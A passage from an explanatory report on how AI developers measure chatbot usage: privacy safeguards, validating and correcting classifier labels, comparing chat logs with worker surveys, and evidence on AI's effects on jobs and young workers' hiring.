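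Rare uses remain the hardest to keep because a category must pass a threshold before it can appear. In *SHIP*, a later Google method, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) give this threshold as 1 + σΦ⁻¹(1 − δ), where σ is the amount of noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ at 10 and δ at one in a million, a category needs a noisy count of about 49. Asking more questions of the same data divides the permitted privacy loss among them, so each question needs more noise and a higher threshold.

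SHIP partly addresses this by asking a model to suggest missing categories from general knowledge. It then releases an artificial table that imitates the real one, including how features combine, such as which tasks go with which occupations. On WildChat, a public set of chatbot conversations, factual answers based on SHIP's output were on average 12.7 percentage points more accurate than those based on the best rival method. But a rare use that appears in neither the data nor the model's suggestions will still be missing.

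The guarantee in Urania covers a single conversation, so it weakens for people who use a chatbot often. If someone had 40 conversations in a sample with ε at 0.04, the combined limit would be e^1.6, or a factor of about five. The guarantee also applies only to what the developer publishes. The developer still holds the original conversations, and differential privacy does not stop an employee or a hacker from reading them.

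### What changed in Anthropic's June 2026 report

Earlier editions of the Economic Index used seven-day samples, which could mislead because people's needs change with the calendar. For its June 2026 report, Anthropic sampled continuously, in enough detail to track usage by the hour. In the United States, conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A single week's sample could have made letters like Priya's look very common or very rare. Personal use also rises from about 35% of chats on weekdays to nearly 50% on weekends.

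The new method also covers sessions with Anthropic's agents, where a short instruction can be a poor guide to what happened. Anthropic therefore added a classifier that sorts Claude's main output into more than 30 categories, such as reports, websites and explanations.

Linking survey answers to usage was a larger change, because it made the person the unit of analysis. Anthropic sampled up to 20 sessions per respondent from mid-May to early June and excluded anyone with fewer than five. When an occupation had few respondents, Anthropic grouped them with people in occupations similarly exposed to AI. The company can now compare how someone uses Claude with what that person expects to happen to their job. But the data cover only a few weeks, so they can show how people differ from one another but not how a person changes over a year.

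### What the safeguards hide

Privacy safeguards hide different kinds of information, so a reviewer who knows which ones a developer used can work out what is likely to be missing from its figures.

| Safeguard | What it hides |
|---|---|
| Removing names and proper nouns | The firm, place or product involved |
| Summarising each conversation briefly | Side remarks and second topics |
| Minimum group sizes | Rare uses and small occupations |
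| Separate samples for each study | Changes in one person's use |
| Random noise | Small groups and small differences |
| No human reading | Mistakes in summaries and labels |

Minimum group sizes are a particular problem for rare but serious harms. Suppose one user in 100,000 develops delusions in long conversations with a chatbot. A sample with one conversation from each of a million users would include about ten such people. Even if all their sampled conversations showed the problem and landed in the same cluster, the group would only just meet the ATLAS minimum and would fall far short of 100. At the same rate, about 7,000 of ChatGPT's roughly 700 million weekly users in July 2025 would be affected.

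A developer can find some rare patterns by searching for them. Before the 2024 American elections, Anthropic had a model pick out conversations about politics and voting, and clustered only those. The safety version of Clio also drops the minimum cluster sizes, so Anthropic's staff can investigate small clusters that outsiders never see. But searching requires some idea of what to look for, and Anthropic warns that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. The absence of a cluster is therefore weak evidence that a harm does not occur.

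Growing dependence is also hard to see because it shows only across a person's conversations over time. Suppose Priya asks Claude for one letter in January, and by December she asks it to write all her letters and to decide which clients to keep. An analyst who sees one transcript at a time would find nothing in a December letter to distinguish it from the January one. In the pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic drew a separate sample for each study, which makes it harder to identify people by combining the results but also means that nobody can use those studies to follow someone like Priya through the year.

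Account records can fill part of this gap without anyone reading a message. Chatterji and colleagues grouped ChatGPT users by sign-up date and found that daily messages per active user grew over time in every group. But these averages leave out people who had stopped using the product, and the growth could reflect either dependence or improvements in the tool's usefulness. It would be better to follow a panel of volunteers for a year or more. Anthropic already tells people who join its interview studies that it may combine their answers with summaries of their usage and compare their answers across studies.

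The rule against reading conversations makes mistakes harder to find. In the spring pilot, the outside researchers wrote questions for Claude to answer about each conversation, and a badly worded question could result in misleading categories. The researchers tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the original conversations. But WildChat users lean towards casual and creative requests, and Anthropic found that some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude conversations. Anthropic removed one question from the Oxford results because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading descriptions.

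## Labelling conversations and measuring the errors

A classifier is a language model that a developer has prompted to label each conversation or message. To estimate how much people use ChatGPT for work, Chatterji and colleagues asked a model whether the user's last message was probably part of doing a job, and told it to answer only 1 or 0. The prompt gave rewriting a complaint to a human resources department as an example of work, and asking whether ice reduces pimples as an example of something that isn't work.

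OpenAI has an exact count of the messages its users send, which was about 2.6 billion a day on consumer plans in June 2025. The classifier labelled about 27% of a random sample as work-related, so the researchers estimated that people sent 716 million work messages a day. The accuracy of that estimate depends on the sample and the labels.

What the statistic means also depends on the wording of the prompt. The model sorted each message into one of 24 topic categories, which the researchers then merged into seven. The examples in the prompt treat a question about how black holes work as a request for tutoring, which falls under "practical guidance". They put a question asking what regenerative agriculture is under "seeking information". Drawing that line elsewhere would produce different shares from the same messages, even if the model made no mistakes.

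### Checking labels against people

The usual way to check a classifier is to have people label some of the same text. OpenAI's researchers had ruled out reading users' messages, so they used WildChat, a public set of chatbot conversations. Three staff annotators labelled 149 messages, and the researchers compared the classifier's answers with the most common human answer. They had used a separate set of 46 messages to choose the prompts and models, since a prompt tuned on the test messages would look more accurate than it is.

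The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people each label 70% of messages as personal and 30% as work. If they did so at random, they would agree 58% of the time. A kappa of 0.83 would then mean that they agreed on about 93% of messages, and a kappa of zero would mean that they agreed no more often than they would by chance.

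| What the label describes | Kappa between two people | Kappa between classifier and most common human label |
|---|---|---|
| Work or not work | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Asking, doing or expressing | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Topic | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Work activity (332 options) | 0.37 | Not reported |
| User's satisfaction | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The comparison overstates how well the classifier does against the people on the first three labels, because the most common answer of three people varies less than one person's answer and is therefore easier to agree with. Chatterji and colleagues also calculated Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters. For the work label, it was 0.66 among the people alone and 0.68 with the classifier as an extra rater. The classifier is therefore about as reliable as one more annotator, which is good enough for many purposes.

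The results in the last two rows are much weaker. Only two people labelled work activities, for 100 messages, and they often chose different but similar options. For a request to write a short story, one person might choose developing artistic content and the other writing material for artistic purposes. The table in OpenAI's appendix gives their kappa as 0.37, but the text beside it gives 0.27. The satisfaction label was hardly better than chance. OpenAI kept it partly because it was somewhat related to users' ratings. But when users gave a thumbs-down, the classifier was about as likely to label the conversation good as bad, so it can't support a developer's claim that few users are unhappy.

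Kappa does not show the direction of the errors. If a classifier wrongly adds as many messages to a category as it wrongly leaves out, the category's share will be correct even if many labels are wrong. OpenAI's classifier chose "seeking information" less often and "practical guidance" more often than the annotators did. If it makes the same mistakes on ChatGPT messages, OpenAI's published figures for information seeking are too low.

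Annotators who are shown a plausible label may accept it, which would make the classifier look more accurate than it is. In *Working with AI*, a study of Microsoft's Copilot, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) used three annotators who had not seen the classifier's answers.

### Correcting the count

Two error rates are more useful than kappa for correcting a published share. Sensitivity is the proportion of real cases that the classifier flags. Specificity is the proportion of other conversations that it correctly leaves alone, and the false positive rate is 1 minus specificity. Together they determine what a developer will observe:

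observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging gives the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade or label text. The correction often makes little difference for common labels. If a classifier labels 27% of messages as work, correctly identifies 90% of work messages and mislabels 5% of the others as work, the true share is about 26%.

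For rare labels the correction can change the conclusion. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found severe potential to distort users' beliefs in 0.076% of conversations with Claude, or 760 in a million. Assume, purely for illustration, that the classifier catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.05% of other conversations. The true rate is then

(0.076% − 0.05%) / (90% − 0.05%) ≈ 0.029%

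A million conversations would contain about 290 real cases. The classifier would flag roughly 260 of them and 500 conversations that are not real cases, so about two-thirds of its 760 flags would be wrong. If its false positive rate were 0.076%, all 760 flags could be mistakes and the true rate could be zero.

Ruling this out requires a large validation set. If the classifier flags none of the conversations that people have judged not to be real cases, the 95% upper limit on its false positive rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of those conversations. Showing that the rate is below 0.05% would therefore take about 6,000 of them. A set of 149, like OpenAI's, could only show that it is below about 2%. Having people read a sample of the flagged conversations and count the real cases would take less work, but privacy rules may forbid it, and it would give no information about the cases that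 the classifier missed.

Missed cases, by contrast, make the observed rate lower than the true rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an AI judge that checked the work of transaction agents, and put its sensitivity at about 20% for patterns of defects. If the classifier for distorted beliefs were that poor and had no false positives, an observed rate of 0.076% would mean a true rate of 0.38%. In one batch the judge flagged nothing, and no formula can recover a true rate from that. The paper also warns against mixing units. Its sensitivity figure is for patterns, while its flag rate is per conversation turn, so combining them gives only a rough illustration. Similarly, an error rate for whole conversations cannot be used to correct a share of messages.

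Developers who rate severity on a scale may report how often the classifier comes within one level of a person's rating. This measure does not show whether a claim about severe cases is accurate either, because such a claim depends only on the boundary between moderate and severe, and the measure ignores mistakes between those two levels. Suppose that 10,000 conversations include no severe cases, but the classifier rates eight moderate ones as severe and gets everything else right. It is within one level every time, yet it reports a severe rate of 0.08% when the true rate is zero.

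Companies that moderate content have more experience with rare labels. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest, an image-sharing site, has run daily for over a year to estimate the share of views that go to content that breaks a given rule. Pinterest normally gives its staff the uncorrected figure, but corrects it for labelling errors once the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the observed rate. For an observed rate of 0.076%, that threshold would be 0.0076%, and showing that a classifier stays below it would take nearly 40,000 clean conversations. When a figure moves suddenly, Pinterest labels the same items again and sends those that most affect the figure to human experts. If it finds that the labels were biased, it corrects the figures for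 the days affected.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when the classifier is weak. With a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 45%, the formula divides by the difference, 0.15, so any error in the observed rate grows nearly sevenfold. The correction also assumes that the error rates from the validation set hold for the conversations in the study, which is doubtful if the validation set is WildChat and the study covers Claude or ChatGPT. Dobi and colleagues avoid this second problem by drawing validation items from the same stream, with the same sampling method, as the items they measure.

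A developer's final figure should also reflect the uncertainty in the measured error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to judge whether pairs of items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar, and checked it on 164 pairs. The researchers resampled both the main data and this small check 10,000 times to obtain a confidence interval that allowed for chance in each. The model had wrongly matched three of the 94 pairs that were not similar (3.2%), so the researchers set the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate was below 3.2%, since false positives alone could explain it.

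### Comparing chat logs with a survey

A classifier can agree with human labellers and still mislead if its categories do not suit the text. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) shows this for work tasks by comparing chat logs with a survey of workers. Its co-author David Deming also worked on OpenAI's study, so the criticism partly concerns his own earlier data.

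The online survey reaches about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 in each round. Workers type in their job title and choose the closest match from a list of suggestions. The survey then shows them the ten most important tasks for that occupation according to O*NET, the US task database. They tick the tasks they do, then those for which they regularly use generative AI. Bick and colleagues combined four rounds from August 2025 to May 2026, with nearly 14,000 workers, and weighted the answers to match official employment data.

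The participants come from a commercial online panel, which is not a random sample of Americans. People may also forget some uses, or not realise that a program they use contains AI. But the rankings of tasks by AI use were fairly stable between rounds, with correlations of about 0.75, so the answers are not just random error.

The survey also includes people who do a task without AI, whom chat logs leave out. In May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. More than 80% of occupations had adoption rates above 20%, but no task had a rate above 70%. The task a worker was doing explained only 11% of the variation in whether they used AI for it. The task and the individual worker together explained 44%, so some people use AI far more than others who do the same work. Published predictions of which occupations AI could affect explained between 5% and 53% of the variation in adoption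 between occupations.

Bick and colleagues then compared the tasks people reported using AI for with the tasks classifiers had found in conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot. They matched all four sources to the same 332 work activities.

| | Survey | ChatGPT | Claude | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common activity | Directing an organisation's operations | Editing documents | Designing computer systems | Gathering information |
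| Its share of AI use | 4.1% | 15.1% | 16.7% | 23.2% |
| Share of the top ten activities | 22% | 53% | 46% | 61% |
| Correlation with survey, 332 activities | – | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Correlation with survey, 9 broad groups | – | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.20 |

All the pairwise correlations between the four sources were below 0.4, including those between one company's logs and another's (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship). A few very large categories cause much of the disagreement. When Bick and colleagues compared only the order of the activities, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.69, so the sources are closer on which activities are common than on how common they are.

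### Why the logs and the survey disagree

The classifier has the text of a conversation but usually no record of the user's job. This matters because O*NET tasks combine an activity with the purpose it serves in a particular occupation. Bick and colleagues give the example of an economics professor who asks AI to help analyse data for a study. In O*NET, this is part of researching a topic in the professor's field. A classifier that has only the request may label it "analyse data" instead, which O*NET does not list as a task for economics professors.

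The classifier assigns conversations from many kinds of work to tasks with general names. It labelled over 15% of ChatGPT messages as editing, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists editing as a task. Many more people edit, but for most of them O*NET includes editing in larger tasks such as preparing reports or drafting legal documents.

This can cause serious mistakes when researchers use chats to work out which occupations use AI. If they credit all the editing to occupations that list it as a task, editors will appear to use AI far more than they do, while lawyers and managers will appear to use it less. The problem affects any measure that assigns chats to occupations through O*NET tasks, including some versions of observed exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that people do with AI according to usage data. Tomlinson and colleagues could not tell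 apart similar tasks from different occupations, so they used the 332 broader activities instead of the nearly 19,000 tasks and allowed a conversation to count towards several. But their Copilot data still differ from the survey more than the other two sources do.

Bick and colleagues suggest labelling chats by basic activities, such as writing or analysing data, perhaps with a list from outside O*NET. Earlier rounds of their survey asked about such activities, and writing ranked first, which fits the ChatGPT data. For questions about occupations, they recommend using the survey's adoption rates instead of figures derived from chats.

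The first suggestion is convincing because it requires the classifier to identify only what the text can show. The second is reasonable too, but the survey shows workers only ten tasks, so a lawyer who uses AI for editing cannot report it unless editing is on the list. Editing accounts for just 0.1% of AI use in the survey, which surely understates how much people edit with AI. The developer could also ask users for their occupation and, if they agree, give it to the classifier along with the text.

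Even perfect labels would not turn chat shares into adoption rates. Bick and colleagues write the number of chats about a task as the product of three quantities:

chats = the task's share of all work × the adoption rate × the number of chats per use

Suppose one task makes up 4% of all work, half the people who do it use AI, and they need two chats each time. Another task makes up 40% of all work, a tenth of the people who do it use AI, and they need one chat each time. Both tasks would produce the same number of chats, even though the adoption rate is five times as high for the first.

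Labelling accounts for only part of the gap between the logs and the survey. The products attract different users, and the Copilot conversations date from January to September 2024, about a year before the first of the four survey rounds. The ChatGPT and Claude data also left out accounts managed by employers. Bick and colleagues could not work out how much each of these differences contributed.

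### The same prompts with different results

OpenAI has published two data series on information seeking that use the same prompts but produce different results. In the 2025 study, information seeking rose from 14% of ChatGPT use in July 2024 to 24% in mid-2025. In version 3.0 of Signals, OpenAI's regular data release, it rose from 16.7% to 18.3% over the same period. Search Engine Journal (2026), a trade publication, compared the two and found no explanation for the difference in the release announcement or its data dictionary.

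The methodology page for an earlier version of Signals offers a partial explanation. For the 2025 study, the researchers picked conversations at random and then took one message from each. Chatterji and colleagues state there that they pick messages at random for Signals, which changes some of the shares. Sampling by message, like Anthropic's sampling by reply, gives long conversations more weight. If people who want a fact tend to ask once and leave, information seeking will have a smaller share in Signals than in the 2025 study.

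This could account for the gap in mid-2025. If each conversation had only one topic and information-seeking conversations contained about 30% fewer messages than the rest, a 24% share of conversations would be an 18.3% share of messages. But in July 2024 the share by message was higher than the share by conversation, so information-seeking conversations would have had to contain about 20% more messages than the rest. People may have started to ask shorter factual questions during that year, but OpenAI has not published the figures that would show it. The change in sampling is a likely cause of the discrepancy, though perhaps not the only one.

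Sampling error is unlikely to explain the six-point difference. The first version of Signals sampled 100,000 messages a month, which gives a margin of error of about a quarter of a percentage point for a share of this size, and version 3.0 samples a million. OpenAI also weighted the first version's messages to match the number sent each day, but described the effect as minor. The 2025 study averaged its shares over 28 days, which might shift a turning point slightly but would not add six percentage points.

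The choice of series matters for a safety claim. A developer worried that people are coming to rely on ChatGPT for facts would see a rise of ten points in one series and less than two in the other. A claim about how many people rely on ChatGPT would need a share of users, which neither sampling method produces, though neither method is wrong.

An assessor should ask the developer to calculate the share both ways for the same few months, with the same classifier, which would show how much of the gap comes from sampling. The assessor also needs the exact prompt and model version, since a new model may answer the same prompt differently. The developer can detect such changes by keeping a fixed set of conversations and relabelling it whenever the model changes. For a rare label, the assessor should ask how many real cases and how many other conversations people checked, and how many of each the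 classifier mislabelled. Those counts should use the same unit as the published figure and come from the same product. Any figure from Signals also needs its version number, because each release so far has revised earlier months.

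## Testing claims about jobs

People on both sides of the argument about AI and unemployment cite an economic index that adds up task labels from millions of conversations, but the index contains no information about who has a job.

### How an index describes work

For each sampled conversation, Claude picks the O*NET task that fits best. In *Economic primitives*, the January 2026 edition of its index, Anthropic (2026) reported that the most common task on Claude.ai, its chat product, was modifying software to correct errors, at 6% of conversations. When Anthropic grouped the tasks by broad occupation, computer and mathematical work made up 34% of Claude.ai conversations and 46% of a separate sample from its API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own software.

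A second label records how the user and Claude divided the work. Anthropic counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth (called directive use), or if the user mainly gives feedback on the result. Augmentation covers learning, working on a task together, and asking Claude to check something the user has done. A small difference in what the user does can change the label. In Anthropic's example, a user who has Claude edit an email and then asks for a more casual version is automating. Priya, the accountant who asked for a gentler tone in a letter about a tax penalty, would probably count as automating too. If she had suggested some sentences of her own, the same conversation might have counted as augmentation.

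These labels describe only the conversation, though people often read them as predictions about jobs. Priya's trainee used to write such letters, so he loses the work whichever label her conversation gets. A café owner who has Claude translate a menu is automating a task, but no translator loses work if the owner would never have paid for a translation.

Two conversations with the same task label can also involve very different amounts of work, since a debugging request may concern one line or a whole program. In January 2026 Anthropic therefore added five groups of measures, which it calls primitives:

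- Task complexity: how long the task would take a person with and without AI, and whether the conversation contains several tasks.
- Skill: how many years of education a reader needs to understand the prompt and the reply, and whether the user could have done the task alone.
- Purpose: work, coursework or personal use.
- Autonomy: how much the user leaves to Claude's judgement.
- Success: whether Claude completed the task.

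Claude supplies all of these by answering questions about each transcript. It estimated that the average task on Claude.ai would take a person 3.1 hours without AI and about 15 minutes with it, and that 67% of the conversations succeeded, compared with 49% in the API sample. Anthropic compared the new classifiers with a researcher's judgement on a small set of transcripts that users had sent in as feedback, and claims only that the measures are directionally accurate. The estimates don't establish that AI makes people twelve times as fast, especially as Claude is assessing its own work and some users would never have attempted the task without it.

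The primitives are more useful for comparing occupations. Anthropic asked what would remain of each job without the tasks it sees Claude doing. Travel agents would lose complex planning and keep ticket purchases, while property managers would lose bookkeeping and keep contract negotiations. A single exposure score would not show this difference. However, the exercise assumes that workers stop doing the tasks for which people use AI.

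### The Anthropic series from 2025 to 2026

Automation on Claude.ai rose sharply during 2025 and then fell part of the way back.

| Sample | Automation | Augmentation | Directive use (part of automation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 56% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | 32% |

Anthropic thinks the underlying trend is still towards automation and that the August figure exaggerated its speed. It suggests new features, such as file creation and memory, may have encouraged people to work more closely with Claude. Anthropic also changed the model that does the labelling between August and November. It describes the effect of such changes as modest, but the fall was only four percentage points, so the new model could explain some of it.

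*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), the March edition, reported that augmentation on Claude.ai had risen slightly again by February and that automation in the API sample had fallen sharply. The June edition gave no new headline figure for either.

The API figures attracted the most attention. In September 2025 Anthropic reported automation of 77% in business use, against 12% for augmentation. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Releases a Report That Confirms AI Is 'Displacing Workers'* misreported this as 77% of businesses. The figure is a share of sampled API records, and one large customer can produce many of them. Each record is also a single prompt and reply, with no link to earlier ones. If an employee spends an hour refining a report through her company's own software, Anthropic may see a series of separate instructions. By February, a large share of the API sample came from Anthropic's programming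 agent, Claude Code, which split its work into many small requests. The fall in automation may therefore be partly due to a change in the mix of records.

The share of tasks that people hand over completely to an AI system can mislead even when it is measured perfectly. Suppose that people bring 100 tasks to the system one year and hand over 50% of them completely, then bring 200 tasks the next year and hand over 40%. The share has fallen, but the number of automated tasks has risen from 50 to 80. If the developer cites the falling share as evidence that there is less pressure on jobs, it has the direction wrong.

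Anthropic sampled one million Claude.ai conversations for each of its last two seven-day studies, regardless of the total, so the published shares don't show whether the number of automated conversations rose or fell. The automated share fell from 49% to 45% between August and November 2025, but an increase of only 9% in total conversations would have kept the number of automated ones constant. Anthropic says its user base has grown rapidly, so that number very probably rose.

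Programming has also been moving from Claude.ai to the API, where automation is more common. This lowers the automated share on Claude.ai even if people automate as much programming as before. The mix of users changes as well. From November to February, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations, partly because some students were on holiday, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%.

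Anthropic's broadest measure counts a job if people have used Claude for at least a quarter of its tasks at some point in the series. By February 2026, about 49% of jobs met that threshold. Because the measure is cumulative, it can't fall, even if workers try AI for a task once and give up on it.

### What the other companies found

Google's ATLAS shows wide but shallow use of AI at work. Iscenko and colleagues analysed 14.7 million interactions from 6 to 19 April 2026 and found work use in 68% of occupations, which account for about 88% of American employment. In the median occupation with any use, AI was used in 21% of tasks. Only 3% of occupations showed use in more than three-quarters of their tasks. Fewer than 10% of conversations about non-routine cognitive work, such as testing hypotheses or creative design, were attempts to automate a task from start to finish.

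The 21% depends partly on the size of the sample. Only 14% of conversational use concerned work, which leaves perhaps two million interactions spread over thousands of tasks. Google drops every cluster with fewer than ten users, so more tasks would reach that minimum in a larger sample even if nobody changed how they worked. Labelling errors can also add tasks that don't belong, since a few misread clusters may make it look as if foresters use AI for something they do by hand.

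Iscenko and colleagues say they found no evidence in ATLAS that AI is about to displace white-collar workers on a massive scale. But they admit that ATLAS provides little evidence on whether AI is reducing entry-level hiring. That limitation deserves more weight, because their task data leave out paid use of the Gemini API and Google's agentic programming tools. In Anthropic's November data, about three-quarters of API records counted as automation. If Google's customers behave similarly, ATLAS leaves out the part of Google's business where automation is most likely.

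OpenAI's October 2026 release of Signals gives figures for 165 work activities. An index by occupation requires more guesswork, because people often use ChatGPT for tasks outside their own occupation. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) compared the tasks in ChatGPT messages with the users' occupations, after setting aside work that is common to many jobs, such as writing and scheduling. Of the remaining messages, 43.5% concerned tasks historically associated with a different occupation from the user's. These made up 16.8% of all work messages, which implies that roughly 60% of work messages were too generic to assign to any occupation.

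OpenAI interprets this as a sign that people are expanding their roles. A marketing manager who writes a small program with ChatGPT may be doing something new, or may be doing what a colleague in engineering used to do for her. Her message to ChatGPT would be the same in both cases. An index that assigns the task to programmers would count this as programmers using AI, when a programmer may have received one fewer request.

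In Microsoft's study, Tomlinson and colleagues gave each occupation an applicability score, which combines how much of the occupation's activity appears in Copilot conversations, how often Copilot completes it and how much of it Copilot can handle. The Decoder reported that the study used 200,000 conversations and found knowledge workers and customer service staff particularly exposed. Tomlinson and colleagues cautioned against treating a high score as a forecast of automation. The score shows where a chatbot can help, and an employer may respond by hiring more people, fewer people or the same number.

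### From use to employment

Suppose ten bookkeepers spend 40% of their time entering data, and AI halves that time. This saves 20% of their working time, so eight people could now do the work of ten. If the firm cuts its prices and gains 25% more clients, it still needs all ten. If it gains none, it may dismiss two people, or wait for two to leave and not replace them. The usage data would look the same at first in every case.

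Anthropic's head of economics writes in *Where Is the AI Jobs Apocalypse?* (McCrory, 2026) that there is no job in which AI systematically handles every task. This is only mildly reassuring, because the bookkeepers' employer can manage with fewer people even though AI has taken over only part of one task. Some economists expect employment to change only once AI reaches every task in a job, because until then the remaining human tasks would limit how much work gets done. Others expect employment to fall as average exposure to AI rises, unless the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks and workers can move to the rest.

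Anthropic's economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory tried to connect usage to employment in March 2026 with their measure of observed exposure. They began with an older set of ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, which gives each O*NET task a 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if the model would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. Massenkoff and McCrory count a feasible task as covered only if it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. Automated use gets full weight and augmentation gets half. They then average over the tasks in an occupation:

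observed exposure = sum over all tasks of (share of working time × weight for AI use)

A payroll clerk might spend 50% of her time on data entry, which people fully automate with Claude, 30% on queries, which they answer with Claude's help, and 20% on meetings. Her occupation's observed exposure would then be 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0, or 65%.

Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75%, and data entry keyers reached 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, were in occupations with a score of zero. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but observed exposure was 33%. Part of that gap arises because the scores rely on data about Claude use. For example, Massenkoff and McCrory had not seen Claude authorise drug refills, a task that a model could speed up and that a pharmacy may do with another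 company's product. Users who answered Anthropic's 2026 survey also thought that AI could do more of their work than observed exposure suggests. Mislabelled tasks affect the scores too, and the half weight for augmentation is a judgement rather than a measurement.

Some evidence suggests that the measure picks up something real. For every ten percentage points of observed exposure in an occupation, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 0.6 percentage points less employment growth between 2024 and 2034. The relationship is slight, and it compares one forecast with another. Massenkoff and McCrory themselves cite a well-known attempt to identify jobs that companies could move abroad. It classed about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable, but most of those jobs were still growing healthily a decade later.

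They then used the Current Population Survey, a large US government survey, to compare unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among those with zero exposure. The gap had grown slightly since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, but they could not distinguish the increase from zero. They estimate that they could have detected a relative rise of about one percentage point. In a workforce of about 160 million, the most exposed quarter is about 40 million people, so a rise that put almost 400,000 of them out of work could have gone unnoticed.

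The two groups are also very different. The exposed workers earn 47% more on average and are almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree. A fall in demand for restaurant meals would raise unemployment among cooks and hide a rise among programmers over the same period. And if AI raised unemployment equally in both groups, for instance because dismissed office workers spent less in restaurants, the method would show no effect of AI.

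Unemployment is a sensible outcome to start with, because an unemployed person wants a job and doesn't have one, whereas a fall in job adverts for one role may accompany a rise for another. But many young people who fail to find a first job have no previous occupation for the survey to record, and some go back to university and stop counting as unemployed. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore looked separately at how often people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs. The rate held steady at about 2% a month for occupations with no exposure. For the most exposed occupations, it was on average 14% lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, a result that only just reached statistical significance. Workers over 25 showed no similar fall. TechInformed noted that Anthropic corrected the chart of these results on 8 March because the labels for the two groups were swapped, so anyone using an early copy would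 draw the opposite conclusion.

Four months later, McCrory summed up 18 months of Anthropic's research by saying he did not see a significant impact of AI on the American labour market. Fortune (2026) reported that unemployment stood at 4.2% in June. That rate is compatible with a sharp drop in hiring for one age group in some occupations, because such a group is a small part of the workforce.

### Why two studies of young workers disagree

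The strongest evidence of harm comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford. They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to follow employment by age and occupation. According to Fortune (2025), the first version of their paper, from August 2025, found a 13% relative decline in employment for early-career workers in the most exposed jobs since companies began to adopt generative AI widely. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations held steady. By March 2026, Massenkoff and McCrory were citing the paper for a fall of between 6% and 16% among workers aged 22 to 25. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors attribute this fall mainly to slower hiring rather than to people losing jobs.

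A relative decline compares employment in exposed occupations with employment in less exposed ones, so it can occur without a fall in numbers. If employment of young people rises by 10% in less exposed occupations and falls by 4% in exposed ones, the relative decline is about 13%. The payroll records cover many more people than a household survey, so changes in a narrow age group are easier to detect. Researchers can also use them to compare occupations within the same firm, so a firm that is doing badly overall should not distort the result.

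In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found nothing similar when they surveyed workers about their use of AI chatbots and linked the answers to official employment records. The Decoder reports that the sample included 25,000 workers and showed no measurable change in wages or working hours, despite high use. Humlum and Vestergaard also did not find that young workers in exposed occupations fared worse at firms that had adopted AI than at other firms.

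The studies differ most in whom they compare. The American researchers compared occupations more exposed to AI with less exposed ones. If companies had hired too many programmers during the pandemic and then cut back, employment among young programmers would have fallen even without AI, and the fall could look like an effect of AI. The Danish researchers compared firms that use AI with firms that don't. A general slump in programming jobs would affect both groups, so it wouldn't explain a difference between them. If young people's employment fell just as much at firms without AI, the most obvious explanation is that something else caused the fall.

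The Danish comparison, however, would miss trainee places lost at firms that don't use AI, either because these firms lose clients to rivals that do or because they expect to need fewer trainees soon. A firm may also count as an adopter long before AI changes how many people it needs, and Danish employers may have responded differently from American ones. The data on wages and hours describe people who already have jobs, whereas slower hiring mostly hurts people who don't.

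The 14% fall in job starts comes from different data, but it is not fully independent confirmation of the Stanford result. Massenkoff and McCrory also compared exposed with unexposed occupations, so the same slump in programming could have misled both teams.

Interviews offer some evidence about the cause. For *Working with AI*, a separate report from Microsoft's study of the same title, Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude and heard of few layoffs but reduced hiring. According to Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*, only two companies said that AI had completely eliminated a role and put someone out of work, but about two-thirds said that they had hired fewer people than they would have without it. Ten had hired more because of AI, mostly to introduce and support it, and nine had cut outside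 contractors.

The companies were all Anthropic customers, chosen for variety rather than to represent the economy, and managers can only guess what would have happened without AI. Still, their answers fit the Stanford finding that the change comes through hiring, and they make it harder to believe that AI plays no part. A slowdown for young Americans in exposed occupations looks real, but how much of it AI has caused remains open. The answers also suggest that layoff counts will miss most of the effect and that payroll records will miss contractors.

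### Anthropic's own workforce

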